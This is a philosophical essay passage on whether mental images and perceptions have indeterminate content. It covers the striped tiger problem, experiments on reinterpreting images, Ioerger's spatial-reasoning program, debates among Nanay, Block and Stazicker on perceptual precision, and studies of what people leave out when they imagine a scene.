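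Pictures and sentences also divide into parts differently. Langland-Hassan, in *On the Ambiguity of Imagery and Particularity of Imaginings*, adapts a principle from Jerry Fodor, on which every part of a picture represents some part of the thing pictured as being some way. We can point to any part of a portrait of the Canadian prime minister and ask which part of the prime minister it represents, but it makes no sense to ask this about the letter P in "the Canadian Prime Minister". A part can satisfy this principle without settling everything about what it represents. For example, a stroke can represent an arm as raised and leave the colour of the sleeve open. The blank paper around a stick figure is a harder case, since it doesn't obviously represent anything.

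### Whether a mental image needs a description

People who draw stick figures share a system of depiction with their viewers. Nobody has agreed on a system for mental images, so something else must determine which properties of an image matter and what they stand for. Fodor argued in 1975 that a description determines both.

Fodor's argument starts from the failure of resemblance to determine what an image represents. Wittgenstein had pointed out that a picture of a man climbing a mountain looks the same as a picture of a man sliding backward down it. Fodor adds an example in which readers look at a flat, pinwheel-like figure and form a mental image of it. With some prompting, they can see the figure as a cube viewed from one corner. Their image resembled a cube all along, even when they took it to be an image of a pinwheel. So resemblance doesn't even determine which three-dimensional shape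 an image represents. Fodor concluded that the things that refer are "images-under-descriptions".

Michael Tye defended a related view in 1991, that a mental image is an array filled with symbols and attached to a sentence that interprets it, such as "This represents an F". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Tye among those who developed the picture theory, so on his view an image can need a description and still be a picture.

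Langland-Hassan agrees that resemblance is not enough to give an image its content, but denies that the image needs a description. The letters c-u-b-e have their meaning because of how English speakers use them, not because of their shape. Words in a language-like code in the brain would also need something outside them to give them content, and philosophers have suggested their causes, their role in a person's thinking or their evolutionary history. If these can give content to a word in the brain without another word, they can do the same for an image. For instance, an image may represent a cube because states of that kind helped our ancestors deal with cubes rather than with flat pinwheels.

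This reply succeeds against the general claim that no image can have content without a description, but it leaves open whether human mental images get their content without one. Fodor could accept that an image can have content by itself and still hold that, in people, descriptions mostly determine what images represent.

Langland-Hassan thinks images do need help to represent particular individuals. You can use the same type of image to imagine Harry's new Corvette or Jennifer's, if the cars are the same year and colour. If two images of the same type must have the same content, neither Harry's car nor Jennifer's can be part of that content. He compares the content of an image to that of the phrase "a bright red tomato", which many tomatoes fit. He calls such content determinate, meaning there is a fact about what it is. It can still be unspecific in the sense that matters for the tiger,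 just as the phrase doesn't specify the tomato's size.

On Langland-Hassan's view, a person's intention determines which individual they imagine. Someone who intends to imagine King's College on fire combines a thought about King's with an image of a burning stone building. Munro and Strohminger disagree. In their example, a person sees Trinity College, hears that it is King's, and later uses the remembered image when trying to imagine King's in flames. They say this person imagines Trinity, because the image came from Trinity. Langland-Hassan says the person does imagine King's, but with an image from the wrong source. Both sides agree that how the image looks doesn't settle which college the person imagines.

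### Reinterpreting an imagined figure

The psychologists Daniel Reisberg and Deborah Chambers tested whether people can find a new interpretation of a mental image. If an image were like a picture that the mind must interpret, people should sometimes be able to reinterpret it. In *Neither Pictures nor Propositions*, they defend the view that images have no separate stage of interpretation. They compare images with other thoughts. It would be odd to believe that you are thinking about tigers and wonder whether you are mistaken about that.

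Someone who already knows both interpretations can replace one image with another, so Reisberg and Chambers needed subjects who had found only one. They chose people unfamiliar with the drawing that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit, and practised with them on other ambiguous figures. They then showed the drawing for five seconds, which was long enough to remember the shape but too short to find both animals. The subjects formed a mental picture of it. After more practice on a figure that looks like either a chef or a dog, they tried to find the other animal in their image, with hints such as looking at its "east corner". Finally, they drew the figure from memory and tried again with the drawing.

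None of the 15 subjects found the other animal in their mental image, but all 15 found it in their own drawing. Across this experiment and four further tests, some with other figures, none of the 55 subjects reversed the figure in a mental image, while 51 did so in their drawings. In one of the later tests, only 6 of 10 succeeded with a drawing. People who had never seen the original figure also found both interpretations in the drawings.

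These people remembered the shape well enough to draw a figure that supports both interpretations, but they couldn't find the second one in imagination. The imagined duck therefore seems to have had only one interpretation, rather than being open between duck and rabbit, even though their memory contained the information needed to see the rabbit.

Reisberg and Chambers found something similar with sounds. When someone says "stress" over and over, listeners can hear it as "dress", "rest" or "tress". Once the experimenters had ruled out guessing and silent speech, people who only imagined the repetitions reliably failed to hear the alternatives.

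Studies in which people mentally rotate letters seem to count against this view, because people often identify the letter only after turning it. Reisberg and Chambers reply that the turned shape reminds people of a letter, and that people then replace their image of the shape with an image of the letter. This reply could explain away almost any discovery, so Reisberg and Chambers looked for a way to predict when an image would remind someone of something.

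The experimenters showed subjects a series of abstract shapes for five seconds each. The tenth was an outline of Texas with its eastern edge at the top. One group mentally rotated each shape, while another thought of a different side as the top. For the tenth shape, following the instruction should have given both groups an upright map. The experimenters then told subjects that the shape resembled a familiar geographic form and asked what it was.

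| Task | Succeeded from the image | Succeeded from their own drawing |
|---|---|---|
| Find the other animal in the duck-rabbit | 0 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Identify Texas after rotating the image | 0 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| Identify Texas after choosing a new top | 7 of 15 | 11 of 15 |

Perhaps the rotated map didn't remind subjects of Texas because they still thought of its eastern edge as its top. Similarly, a square that turns looks like a tilted square rather than a diamond, because we keep track of which side was the top. The same pattern appeared with another figure, in which subjects discovered an old man when they treated the bottom edge as the top, and a map of the United States when they treated the left edge as the top.

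The Texas results are less clear-cut than those for the duck-rabbit, because nearly half of the rotation group could not identify Texas even on paper. They also show that people can discover something unexpected in an image if they change how they think of its orientation. So the evidence supports the claim that how a person understands an image limits what they can find in it, but not the stronger claim that images can never be reinterpreted. Fodor could identify this understanding with a description, and Langland-Hassan with the image's role in thought. The experiments are consistent with both views.

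### A program that has to draw something definite

Computer scientists ran into the problem of the tiger when they wrote programs that reason with images. Ioerger (1991), in *Imagery and Categories*, calls it the Indeterminacy Problem. A description may leave out a detail, but the program must give that detail some value to draw the image. If the program later uses the image to answer a question, it may report that arbitrary value as though it were part of the description.

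A program by Lois Boggess made this error. It turned sentences into a three-dimensional grid of filled and empty cells, which it examined to answer questions. Given "The shelf is on the wall" and "The fly is on the wall", it used default positions that happened to put the fly below the shelf. When asked whether the fly was below the shelf, it output yes. The fly had an exact position in the grid, but nothing in the input had specified it.

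The psychologist Stephen Kosslyn, a leading defender of the picture theory, had a model that avoided the problem only because it had a different purpose. It was designed to retrieve a default image of something, such as a car, and scan it to answer questions, for instance about the distance between the front and rear wheels. Kosslyn suggested that images could be sketchy if the model left details out, but Ioerger found it unclear how this would work. An empty cell could mean that nothing is there or that nobody has specified what is there, and the model would need some way to tell these apart.

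Ioerger's own program, ISR, keeps the exact image but changes how the computer uses it. It places three points, X, Y and Z, on a ten-by-ten grid and keeps a list of the user's assertions about them, which use the relations left, right, above and below. It scores how well an arrangement fits each statement, from 0 to 1. "X is left of Y" scores highest when X is directly left of Y, and the score falls toward 0 as the line between them approaches the vertical. If a statement scores q, its negation scores 1 − q. An arrangement's score for a whole list of statements is its lowest score on any one of them.

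When the user makes a new assertion, the program moves the points a little at a time and keeps each change that improves the overall score. If the user asserts that X is above Y, the best arrangement puts X directly above Y. If the user then adds that X is to the right of Y, the program shifts the points until X is diagonally above and to the right of Y.

To answer a question, ISR tries to adjust the current image to fit both the statement in question and everything the user has asserted. It then tries the same with the statement's negation. It counts an attempt as successful if the score passes a cut-off.

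| Statement can be made to fit | Negation can be made to fit | Output |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | yes |
| no | yes | no |
| yes | yes | unspecified |
| no | no | contradiction |

If the user asserts that X is left of Y and Y is left of Z, ISR outputs "yes" when asked whether X is left of Z. When asked whether X is above Y, it outputs "unspecified", regardless of their heights in the current image. In effect, it looks for one situation in the set A where the statement is true and another where it is false. Hume described something similar when he wrote that other triangles crowd into the mind to refute a false generalisation.

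The method can wrongly treat a possibility as ruled out. Small adjustments sometimes lead to an arrangement that no further small change improves, although a better one exists elsewhere. A cut-off that is too high can cause the same error. Suppose the user has said only that X is left of Y and asks whether X is above Y. The best arrangement for both statements is diagonal, and each statement might score only 0.5. With a cut-off of 0.6, the program would output "no" instead of "unspecified", although the input leaves the question open. Ioerger left the cut-off to be set by experiment, and he recognised that real objects, such as a tiger with stripes, would be much harder to adjust than three points.

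Ioerger concluded that his model discredits the classical argument against imagery. It does show that a system can use fully exact images without treating every detail in them as true. A descriptionalist could object that the answers really come from the list of assertions, since the program has to consult it to tell which details matter. Ioerger can reply that the program gets its answers by adjusting and scoring images, without proving anything from the list alone. But the image doesn't determine the answers by itself. Suppose the grid shows X, Y and Z in a row from left to right. If the user has asserted only that X is left of Y, the program should output "unspecified" when asked whether Y is left of Z. If the user has also asserted that Y is left of Z, it should output "yes", even though the grid is the same.

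## The view that openness is part of the content

A stick figure leaves open what the person is wearing because none of its marks represent clothes. By contrast, if you take off your glasses and look at a street sign, you still see roughly where its edges are. The philosopher Michael Tye explains blurred vision as a "failure to comment" on exact positions. Nanay replies in *Perceiving Indeterminately* that blurred vision does represent positions, but less specifically.

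If Nanay is right, the openness is part of what the percept (a single state of perceiving something) represents, not a gap in it. The set A of situations in which the percept would be accurate rules out some positions for each edge but leaves several possible. Philosophers disagree about what takes the place of an exact value. It could be a broad property, a range of values or a spread of confidence.

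### A scarlet dress in poor light

In Nanay's example, you wake up while it is still dark, and a scarlet dress is lying on a chair. At first you see its outline and hardly any colour. As the room gets lighter, the dress looks reddish, then red, then bright red, and finally scarlet. The dress stays the same, so something about your perception must have changed.

Nanay thinks perception attributes one determinable after another, each more specific than the last. A percept of the dress as red is accurate if the dress is scarlet or crimson and inaccurate if it is blue. So when the light improves, your percepts become more specific, but the earlier ones were already accurate.

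In *The Puzzle of Perceptual Precision*, Block discusses contents that are ranges of values, and he calls the width of a range its precision. A percept of someone as between 5 feet 8 and 5 feet 10 is more precise than one of them as between 5 feet 6 and 6 feet. Each is inaccurate if the person's height falls outside its range. Two percepts can therefore differ and both be accurate. If you see a person as 5 to 6 feet tall on one occasion and 6 to 7 feet tall on another, both percepts are accurate if the person is exactly 6 feet tall.

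The philosopher John Morrison, whose view Nanay opposes, thinks perception comes in degrees of confidence, as belief does. You can be more or less confident that you will get a job, and on this view your perception can involve more or less confidence that the dress is scarlet. That confidence increases as the room gets lighter.

It is less obvious what would make a state of confidence inaccurate. Suppose your percept assigns 70 percent confidence to the dress being scarlet. If the 70 percent is part of the content, the percept is accurate only if there is a 70 percent chance that the dress is scarlet. The dress already has a colour, so that chance must be a fact about something else, such as how often a dress is scarlet when light of this kind reaches your eyes. If the 70 percent is the strength with which you perceive the dress as scarlet, the content is true or false, and the confidence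 is better or worse rather than accurate or inaccurate.

One standard way to grade confidence is the Brier score. For each possible colour, take the gap between your confidence and the truth (1 for the actual colour, 0 for the others), square it, and add up the squares. A perfect score is 0, and the worst is 2. Suppose that at dawn your percept gives 60 percent to scarlet, 30 percent to crimson and 10 percent to orange. Compare it with a percept of the dress as red and with a percept of its colour as somewhere between crimson and orange, a range that includes scarlet:

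| Actual colour | Determinable: red | Range: crimson to orange | Confidence: Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarlet | accurate | accurate | 0.26 |
| Crimson | accurate | accurate | 0.86 |
| Orange | inaccurate | accurate | 1.26 |
| Blue | inaccurate | inaccurate | 1.46 |

The example of an orange dress distinguishes determinables from ranges only if determinables have to be familiar colour categories. Nanay doesn't require this. He says that a range can be thought of as a determinable of any smaller range inside it. Stazicker (2018), in *The Visual Presence of Determinable Properties*, also counts being between 5 and 10 cm long as a determinable. So for simple magnitudes, the determinable and range accounts are nearly the same.

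The confidence account differs more clearly, because it treats a scarlet dress as a better match for the percept than a crimson one, while the other accounts treat them alike. Morrison uses this difference as an objection. When you see the dress in poor light, one shade seems most likely and others less so, as in a bell curve, and it is hard to see how the single property of being red could account for that.

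Nanay replies that representing a determinable doesn't make all its determinates equally likely. If he tells you that his armchair is red and asks you to picture it, you will probably favour the shades you have seen on armchairs. But if these differences in likelihood are part of how the dress looks, Nanay has brought back the spread of probability that he wanted to avoid. If they are only expectations you bring to the dress, he has denied Morrison's description of how it looks, and he needs an argument for that.

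Nanay credits another argument for confidence to Jessie Munton. Seeing the dress in poor light can justify being 70 percent sure that it is scarlet. If the percept contains no probabilities, they must be added somewhere between the percept and the belief. Nanay answers that this argument relies on the assumption that perception and belief are attitudes to the same kind of proposition, an assumption many philosophers now reject. He also thinks his account is simpler, because we need determinables anyway to explain blur, attention and peripheral vision.

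### Lines that look the same length

Hume thought that nothing could appear to the senses without an exact degree of every quality. Stazicker rejects this for visible lengths and shapes, though he thinks the case for colour is more controversial.

He begins with a puzzle about a long row of lines. No line looks different in length from the one next to it, but the first and last lines clearly do look different. If every line looked to have some exact length, then somewhere in the row two neighbours would have to differ in the length they looked to have. Yet no two neighbours look different. Stazicker's solution is that each line looks to have a length within some range, and that we see two lines as different when their ranges don't overlap. For example:

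- Line a looks between 9.995 and 10.005 cm long.
- Line b looks between 10.002 and 10.012 cm long.
- Line c looks between 10.010 and 10.020 cm long.

Lines a and b could be exactly the same length, and so could b and c. But a and c could not, so they are the only pair that looks different. The ranges are just a way for theorists to describe the content, and nobody looking at a line sees a figure such as 9.995.

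A drawback of this solution is that lines a and b have different ranges, even though they don't seem to look different in any way. Stazicker accepts that we can't tell by introspection exactly which properties our experiences present, even in good light.

Stazicker's positive argument comes from the limits of eyesight. If a line were very slightly longer, the visual system would respond in the same way. Its response does depend on whether the length is within some small range, so we have reason to include a range in the content, but nothing more exact. Someone could insist that the content is an exact length and that a near miss counts as accurate, in the way that "France is hexagonal" can count as true. Stazicker replies that we have a reason to give "hexagonal" an exact meaning, because geometers use the word exactly, but that nothing in vision, or in what people do on the basis of vision,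 depends on an exact length.

### How exact numbers can carry a spread

None of these accounts requires anything blurry in the brain. Suppose a computer stores two numbers, 30 and 5, about a line it has filmed. The program uses 30 as its best estimate of the line's tilt in degrees and 5 as the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the probability spreads around that estimate. Both numbers are exact, but together they represent the tilt as probably between 20 and 40 degrees, because about 95 percent of the probability on a bell curve lies within two standard deviations of the center. If the program instead used the 5 to record which camera took the film, the same pair would represent no spread.

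Ma, Beck and colleagues (2006), in *Bayesian inference with probabilistic population codes*, proposed that groups of neurons can carry a spread without having separate cells for it. Many cells in the visual cortex fire most for a preferred tilt and less for other tilts. Let fᵢ(s) be the average number of spikes (electrical pulses) that cell i fires in response to tilt s, and let rᵢ be the number it fires on a particular occasion. This number varies at random. Suppose that it follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for random events with a known average rate, and that the cells vary independently. The probability of seeing rᵢ spikes is then

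p(rᵢ | s) = fᵢ(s)^rᵢ × e^(−fᵢ(s)) / rᵢ!

We can multiply these probabilities across the cells and use Bayes' rule to work back from the spikes to the tilt. If the cells cover all tilts evenly, their average total firing is the same for every tilt, and the exponential terms combine into a constant. Taking logarithms gives

log p(s | r) = log p(s) + Σ rᵢ log fᵢ(s) + constant

Here p(s) is how probable each tilt was beforehand, and p(s | r) is how probable it is given the spikes. When all tilts were equally probable beforehand and each cell's average response is a bell curve of width w around its preferred tilt sᵢ, the result is also a bell curve, with

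centre = Σ rᵢsᵢ / Σ rᵢ and spread = w / √(Σ rᵢ)

Suppose cells have a width of 20 degrees, and those preferring 10, 30 and 50 degrees fire 4, 8 and 4 spikes while the rest stay silent. The centre is 480/16, or 30 degrees, and the spread is 20/√16, or 5 degrees, which are the two numbers the computer stored. In dim light the same cells might fire only 1, 2 and 1 spikes. The centre stays at 30 degrees, but the spread doubles to 10. Every spike count is an exact whole number, and a lower total gives a wider spread.

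Walker, Cotton and colleagues (2020) tested the general idea in *A neural basis of probabilistic computation in visual cortex*. They recorded from the visual cortex of monkeys that were sorting striped patterns into two categories by tilt. Both categories had the same average tilt, but one had a narrow spread of tilts and the other a wide spread. A pattern with a tilt near the average was therefore more likely to belong to the narrow category, and a pattern with a tilt far from the average was more likely to belong to the wide one.

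In this task, the best boundary between the categories depends on how uncertain the viewer is about the tilt. If the categories have standard deviations of 3 and 15 degrees, a viewer who knows the tilt exactly should choose the wide category when the tilt is more than about 5.5 degrees from the average. A viewer whose estimate of the tilt has a standard deviation of 10 degrees should choose it only when the estimate is more than about 13 degrees from the average, since even narrow-category patterns will often seem far from the average.

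For each trial, Walker and colleagues calculated how well each possible tilt would explain the recorded activity. This gave them a curve with a width as well as a peak. The curves predicted the monkeys' choices better than a model that used each trial's best estimate but the same spread throughout. This was true even among trials with the same tilt, so the result doesn't just reflect some patterns being harder to see than others.

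A sceptic could doubt that the visual cortex represents uncertainty. Anyone who knows how a noisy signal varies can calculate a probability distribution from it. If a thermometer is often off by a degree or two, a forecaster who knows this can turn a reading of 18 degrees into a spread of probable temperatures, but the thermometer still only represents the temperature as 18. The sceptic could say that the neurons likewise provide only a noisy estimate, from which the experimenters calculated the curve.

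The monkeys' choices make this harder to maintain, because something in their brains apparently used the width of the curve, or something that varied with it. The sceptic can reply that later brain areas may just respond to weak firing, without using a full distribution. But in the formula, weak firing is what widens the spread, so both sides could accept the same mechanism and still disagree about whether it is enough to represent a probability. Nanay accepts that Bayesian models of perception involve states with indeterminate content, but denies that these models show that perception represents probability distributions. The experiment doesn't refute him, since a monkey could use a probability that isn't part of how the pattern looks to it.

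### Carrasco's experiments on attention

Ned Block has used experiments on attention to question whether the content of perception determines what perceiving is like. Most of these experiments come from the laboratory of the psychologist Marisa Carrasco, and many use patches of light and dark stripes. A patch's contrast is the difference between its highest and lowest brightness, divided by their sum. If the lightest parts measure 61 units and the darkest 39, the contrast is 22/100, or 22 percent.

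In an experiment that Carrasco and colleagues published in 2004, subjects kept their eyes on a central point while a dot flashed on one side and drew their attention there. Two tilted patches then appeared, one on each side, and vanished before the subjects could move their eyes. The subjects had to report which way the higher-contrast patch was tilted. From their answers, the experimenters could infer which patch they took to have the higher contrast without asking them to compare the contrasts directly.

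Subjects treated an attended 22 percent patch as equal to an unattended 28 percent patch, and an attended 16 percent patch as equal to an unattended 22 percent patch. In a later experiment with squares that had a small gap in one side, an attended gap of 0.20 degrees of visual angle matched an unattended gap of 0.23 degrees.

The subjects might have seen no difference and just picked the attended patch, so Carrasco's group asked them about the lower-contrast patch instead. Attention still made a patch seem higher in contrast, though sometimes the effect was slightly smaller. They also found that attention affects how saturated a colour looks but not its hue, whereas a habit of choosing the attended side should affect both. The psychologist Keith Schneider still thinks the results reflect how noticeable a patch is rather than how it looks. Block considers the evidence for a real change in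 appearance overwhelming, though he accepts that attention also somewhat affects how people decide.

A patch's apparent contrast also depends on where it appears. According to Block, a patch with 30 percent contrast above the point where you are looking looks about the same as a patch with 10 percent contrast the same distance to the right, though people vary a lot.

### Block's argument from precision

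Block's target is representationism, the view that an experience is like what it is like because of what it represents. His argument about the patches goes like this:

1. The attended 22 percent patch and the unattended 28 percent patch look the same in contrast. If representationism is true, the two percepts attribute the same contrast.
2. Both percepts are accurate.
3. So the contrast they attribute must be a range that includes at least 22 to 28 percent.
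4. When you look straight at each patch in turn and attend to it, the two look clearly different.
5. So your experience of contrast is more precise when you look straight at a patch and attend to it.
6. If representationism is true, the content must then be more precise as well.
7. But experiments suggest that looking straight at a patch and attending to it do not make the content more precise.

Block concludes that there is some reason to doubt representationism. He is cautious partly because step 4 requires more than an ability to tell the patches apart. People might be able to do so even if the contents were 10 to 30 percent for one patch and 10.5 to 30.5 percent for the other. Block thinks that patches with such similar contents could not look as different as these do.

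Block defends step 2 by asking which amount of attention shows a patch as it really is. Attention might distort things to reveal detail, as a magnifying glass does, or it might correct a distortion. He finds no principled reason to prefer either answer. The visual system is also noisy, so the same patch looks slightly different from one moment to the next even when nothing else changes. If all these variations were errors, most perception would be illusory, but Block follows the philosopher Tyler Burge in holding that perceptual states would have no content without a history of accurate perception.

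Prettyman's *Perceptual Precision* takes widespread inaccuracy more seriously. People overestimate how steep hills are, and she argues that this can help them by exaggerating small differences in slope that matter for action. She calls this ability to make fine distinctions "precision", so a percept can be precise in her sense and still inaccurate. If attention works similarly, step 2 is false and the patches give us no reason to include wide ranges in the content.

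Someone who accepts the confidence account can also resist step 2. A percept that spreads its confidence between 22 and 28 percent can favour the wrong value without being simply inaccurate. Block objects that placing the peak at any particular value means treating some amounts of attention as closer to the truth than others, which he sees no good reason to do. He could accept a spread that gave both ends of the range the same probability. But a confidence theorist may accept that some percepts are closer to the truth than others, even if nobody knows which.

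The evidence for step 7 comes from several experiments that Block describes. In one, Hess and Field (1993) had people judge the positions and contrasts of patches. Errors about position grew by a factor of 14 from the centre of vision to the edge, while errors about contrast did not grow significantly. So peripheral vision is less precise about position, but apparently not about contrast.

Asplund and colleagues (2014) studied attention directly, using a rapid series of coloured discs with two squares among them. When the second square follows the first by 200 to 400 milliseconds, people often miss it because they are still attending to the first. The subjects picked the second square's colour from a wheel of 180 colours. Their answers were much more scattered when their attention was elsewhere. These answers fitted a mixture of random guesses spread around the whole wheel and answers clustered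 around the true colour just as tightly as when attention was free. Withdrawing attention seems to have made people miss the square more often, without making them see its colour less precisely when they did see it.

In another experiment, Ling and colleagues (2009) tested whether attention strengthens the visual system's signal or narrows it. They showed people moving dots with different amounts of random motion. Strengthening the signal helps mainly when there is little random motion, since it boosts the random motion too. Narrowing the signal, by filtering out irrelevant directions, helps most when there is a lot. Attending to the place where the dots would appear helped only when there was little random motion, which suggests that it strengthened the signal without filtering it. Attending to a particular direction of motion both strengthened and filtered the signal.

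These experiments support step 7 only if the scatter of people's answers shows how wide a range each percept covers. Block admits that the colour experiment doesn't test the precision of any single percept. Suppose that every time you saw the square, your percept covered a quarter of the colour wheel. If you always clicked on the middle of that range, your answers could still cluster tightly around the true colour. Your answers could also scatter widely if each percept were narrow but landed in a different place each time. The scatter measures how much the vehicle and the response vary from trial to trial, which may differ from the width of the content.

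### Overlapping ranges and unspecific experiences

In an earlier paper, Block argued that no single look corresponds to a contrast of "22 percent plus or minus 6", just as nothing looks "rectangular or triangular or circular". Stazicker replies that a determinable is more than a list of alternatives. The lengths between 8 and 12 cm are neighbouring values of a single property, and attributing that range to a line is different from attributing a list of exact lengths joined by "or". His reply works well for lengths, and contrast is the same simple kind of magnitude.

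Stazicker's rule about overlapping ranges also suggests an answer to the later argument. Suppose the percept of the attended 22 percent patch has the content 21 to 26 percent, and the percept of the unattended 28 percent patch has the content 24 to 29 percent. Both percepts are accurate, and because the ranges overlap, the patches don't look different. When you look straight at the patches in turn, the contents might be 19.5 to 24.5 percent and 25.5 to 30.5 percent. These ranges don't overlap, so the patches look different. All four ranges are 5 points wide, so they have moved without getting narrower, as we would expect from step 7.

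This answer rejects step 1. The patches don't look different, but they don't have the same content either. Block knows that patches can fail to look different without looking the same, but he thinks that not looking different is good evidence of looking the same.

Finer differences raise a problem for this answer. According to a figure Block once used, people can tell patches like these apart when their contrasts differ by only about 2 points. If patches look different only when their ranges don't overlap, and each range is centred on the patch's true contrast, then the ranges in direct vision must be less than 2 points wide. But a range that contains 22 and a range that contains 28 can overlap only if their average width is at least 3 points. For the 10 and 30 percent patches, the average must be at least 10. So the ranges must still get narrower in direct vision, as Block says representationism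 requires. Stazicker can avoid this conclusion if people sometimes tell things apart even though the ranges overlap, by judging which is probably greater. He allows for this, but it complicates his explanation of why neighbouring lines look the same.

Fink, in *Phenomenal Precision and Some Possible Pitfalls*, questions the idea that experiences themselves can be more or less precise. Block's example is an object that looks crimson close up and merely red from far away. Fink considers a dark red patch that looks red and also looks cayenne66, his name for its exact shade. If both properties count towards the precision of the experience, one experience has two precisions. If only the exact shade counts, all colour experiences are equally precise, provided each includes an exact shade. If only the broadest property counts, they are also all equally precise, because everything we see looks like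 something.

Fink concludes that precision can vary in an interesting way only if something can look red without looking any particular shade of red. He points out that this is awkward for Block because of a dispute about an experiment by George Sperling, in which people who glimpsed a grid of letters could name only a few. Block has argued that they experienced all the letters in detail, while his opponents say they experienced some only as letters of some kind. If Block accepts unspecific experiences of colour, he makes it easier for his opponents to claim unspecific experiences of letters.

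A defender of Block can reply that precision belongs to the experience of a particular property, so two precisions need not conflict. An experience can represent a face's fearfulness within a wide range and its skin colour within a narrow one. We would also need evidence that vision represents a patch as red in addition to representing its exact shade, and more evidence that it represents the patch as "something". These replies answer the charge of contradiction, but Block's own example still needs an object that looks red without looking any exact shade, so he can't avoid unspecific experience altogether.

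### What is imprecise about an imprecise experience

"Imprecise experience" could mean several things. Firing rates in the brain are exact even when the colour they represent is unspecific, so "imprecise" doesn't describe the vehicle.

Nanay and Stazicker hold that what the experience represents is imprecise. The dress looks red, and "red" covers many shades. Fink considers the possibility that the experience is fully specific but people's introspective access to it is not. On that view, someone who says the dress looked merely red would be reporting what they managed to notice.

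Block needs the phrase to describe what the experience is like for the person who has it, separately from what it represents. He says that no definition is possible and that readers have to recognise the phenomenon for themselves. But his example describes the experience by naming a property of the object, and an object that looks merely red seems to be one that your experience represents only as red. To separate what the experience is like from what it represents, Block relies on judgements about which patches look "clearly" different and on experiments that measure scatter instead of the width of a content. Until someone finds a way to measure the precision of an experience without relying on how the object looks, it seems safer to use "imprecise" for what the experience represents.

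## Whether the missing detail is absent or only unnoticed

A dress that seems merely red in poor light may still look an exact shade that the viewer fails to notice. Similarly, when someone can't say how many stripes an imagined tiger had, perhaps it had no particular number, or perhaps it had 54 and the person didn't notice the number.

### The speckled hen

A. J. Ayer (1940) and Roderick Chisholm (1942) discussed a version of this puzzle about a real animal. Suppose you glance at a speckled hen and can't tell how many speckles it has. The hen has an exact number, say 48, but it is less clear whether your experience shows you 48 speckles. If it does, you have missed something about your own experience. If it doesn't, an experience can show speckles without showing any particular number. According to Fink, Michael Tye accepts the second option and thinks we can experience the speckles without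 experiencing each one.

The puzzle also came up in the dispute over mental pictures. As the psychologist Ullman recounts in *The Mind's Lazy Eye*, Kosslyn and colleagues answered the striped tiger argument in 2006 by pointing out that people can be just as unsure how many stripes a real tiger has.

Being unsure how many stripes a real tiger has doesn't show that it lacks an exact number, so the same uncertainty can't show that an imagined tiger lacks one. But Kosslyn's reply doesn't show that the imagined tiger has an exact number either. We can look again at a real tiger, or count its stripes in a photograph. Someone who looks again at an imagined tiger might just add stripes.

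### Three claims that conflict

Fink turns the puzzle into a set of claims that each seem right but can't all be true:

1. The dreamer had an image of a tiger and, like any image, it had a definite number of stripes.
2. The dreamer doesn't know how many stripes the image had.
3. People know every feature of their own experiences.

If the image had 54 stripes, claim 3 implies that the dreamer knows this, which contradicts claim 2. Fink thinks the evidence for claim 2 is too strong to deny. He considers the possibility that a dreamer forced to guess would always guess correctly, but nobody else can observe the dream to check the guesses.

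That leaves three ways out, because claim 1 says both that there was an image and that it was definite:

- *Not Known*: the image had a definite number of stripes and the dreamer missed it, so claim 3 is false.
- *None*: there was no image. Dennett once suggested that dreams might be false memories rather than experiences during sleep. Asking about the stripes would then be like asking whether the present king of France is bald.
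- *Neither-Nor*: there was an image, but it had no definite number of stripes.

Fink argues against Neither-Nor. If the tiger had no definite number of stripes and people knew this, they should say so, but instead they hesitate as though there were an answer they didn't know. A defender could reply that people can't tell that the number is missing. But this reply gives up claim 3, without which the puzzle no longer gives a reason to deny that the image was definite.

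Fink also points out that a brain event always has definite properties, so an experience that was itself indefinite could not be a brain event. This doesn't count against unspecific content, because a brain event with definite properties can still have unspecific content. Fink accepts that contents are often unspecific and calls this trivial, since even "The cat is on the mat" leaves the cat's breed open. He disputes the further claim that what the dream is like for the dreamer can also be unspecific.

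People don't always hesitate. When researchers ask whether people dream in colour or in black and white, and allow other answers, up to 20 percent say neither, according to Fink. This is what we would expect if Neither-Nor were right. Fink himself thinks that the right solution differs from case to case, and he doubts that data can settle the matter as long as only the person having an experience can observe it.

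### Sperling's letters

George Sperling's 1960 experiments offer some evidence that people can have more detail than they can report. He briefly showed people twelve letters in three rows of four. When he asked for the whole grid, they could name only about four letters. In another version, he played a tone after the grid had vanished, and its pitch indicated which row to name. According to Fink, they named the letters in that row almost without error.

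The subjects couldn't know in advance which row they would be asked for, so their score on one row can be used to estimate how much of the whole grid was still available. Someone who can name three letters from any row must have about 3 × 3 = 9 letters available when the tone sounds. That is more than twice as many as people could name when asked for the whole grid.

So the subjects' brains held details that the subjects mostly could not report. Philosophers disagree about whether the subjects also experienced those details. Block thinks they experienced every letter in detail, which is a form of Not Known. Stazicker and the philosopher Richard Brown think the subjects at first experienced many of the letters only as letters, and that the information about which letters they were stayed unconscious until the tone made it available. Rick Grush similarly suggests that an experience can present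 its object as clear, and as a possible source of answers to questions about detail, without presenting the details.

Both readings predict the same scores, because both allow the information to survive until the tone. The scores still give some support to the view that an imagined tiger has unnoticed stripes, since they show that a person can fail to report a detail that the brain contains. But Sperling could check people's answers against the letters he had shown them, and there is no similar way to check a report about an imagined tiger.

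### A person knocks a ball off a table

Speckles and stripes are hard to count even when we are looking at them. Ullman notes that most of the properties in the earlier debate were of this sort, such as the number of dots on a ceiling or the exact shade of a purple cow. In five studies with more than 1,800 people, Bigelow and colleagues instead asked about properties that would be obvious in a real scene.

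In one study, experimenters told participants to imagine, as vividly as they could, a person walking into a room and knocking a ball off a table. They then asked whether each of nine properties had been part of the mental image, including the colour and size of the ball, the shape and size of the table, and the person's height and hair colour. According to Scientific American's *Images in the Mind's Eye Are Quick Sketches*, 78 percent of participants had left out at least two of the nine. Ullman says that most people left out between two and four.

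Participants left out some properties far more often than others. Nearly everyone had imagined the size of the ball, and Discover's *Why your imagination may be leaving out crucial details* adds that a strong majority had imagined its colour and path, the person's gender, and the size and shape of the table. Many people had not imagined the person's height or hair colour. A second study used other scenes, such as someone walking down a supermarket aisle and putting a piece of fruit in a bag. Nearly everyone who imagined the fruit gave it a size, but very few people imagined the clothes, age, gender or build of the person in their scene. If participants had been saying "no" at random to get through the questions, we would expect similar rates for every property.

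Participants could also have answered "No" to mean "I forget", so the experimenters ran the study again and added the options "I don't know", "I don't remember" and "Other". Participants chose these only about 4 percent of the time, and the pattern of answers was the same as before.

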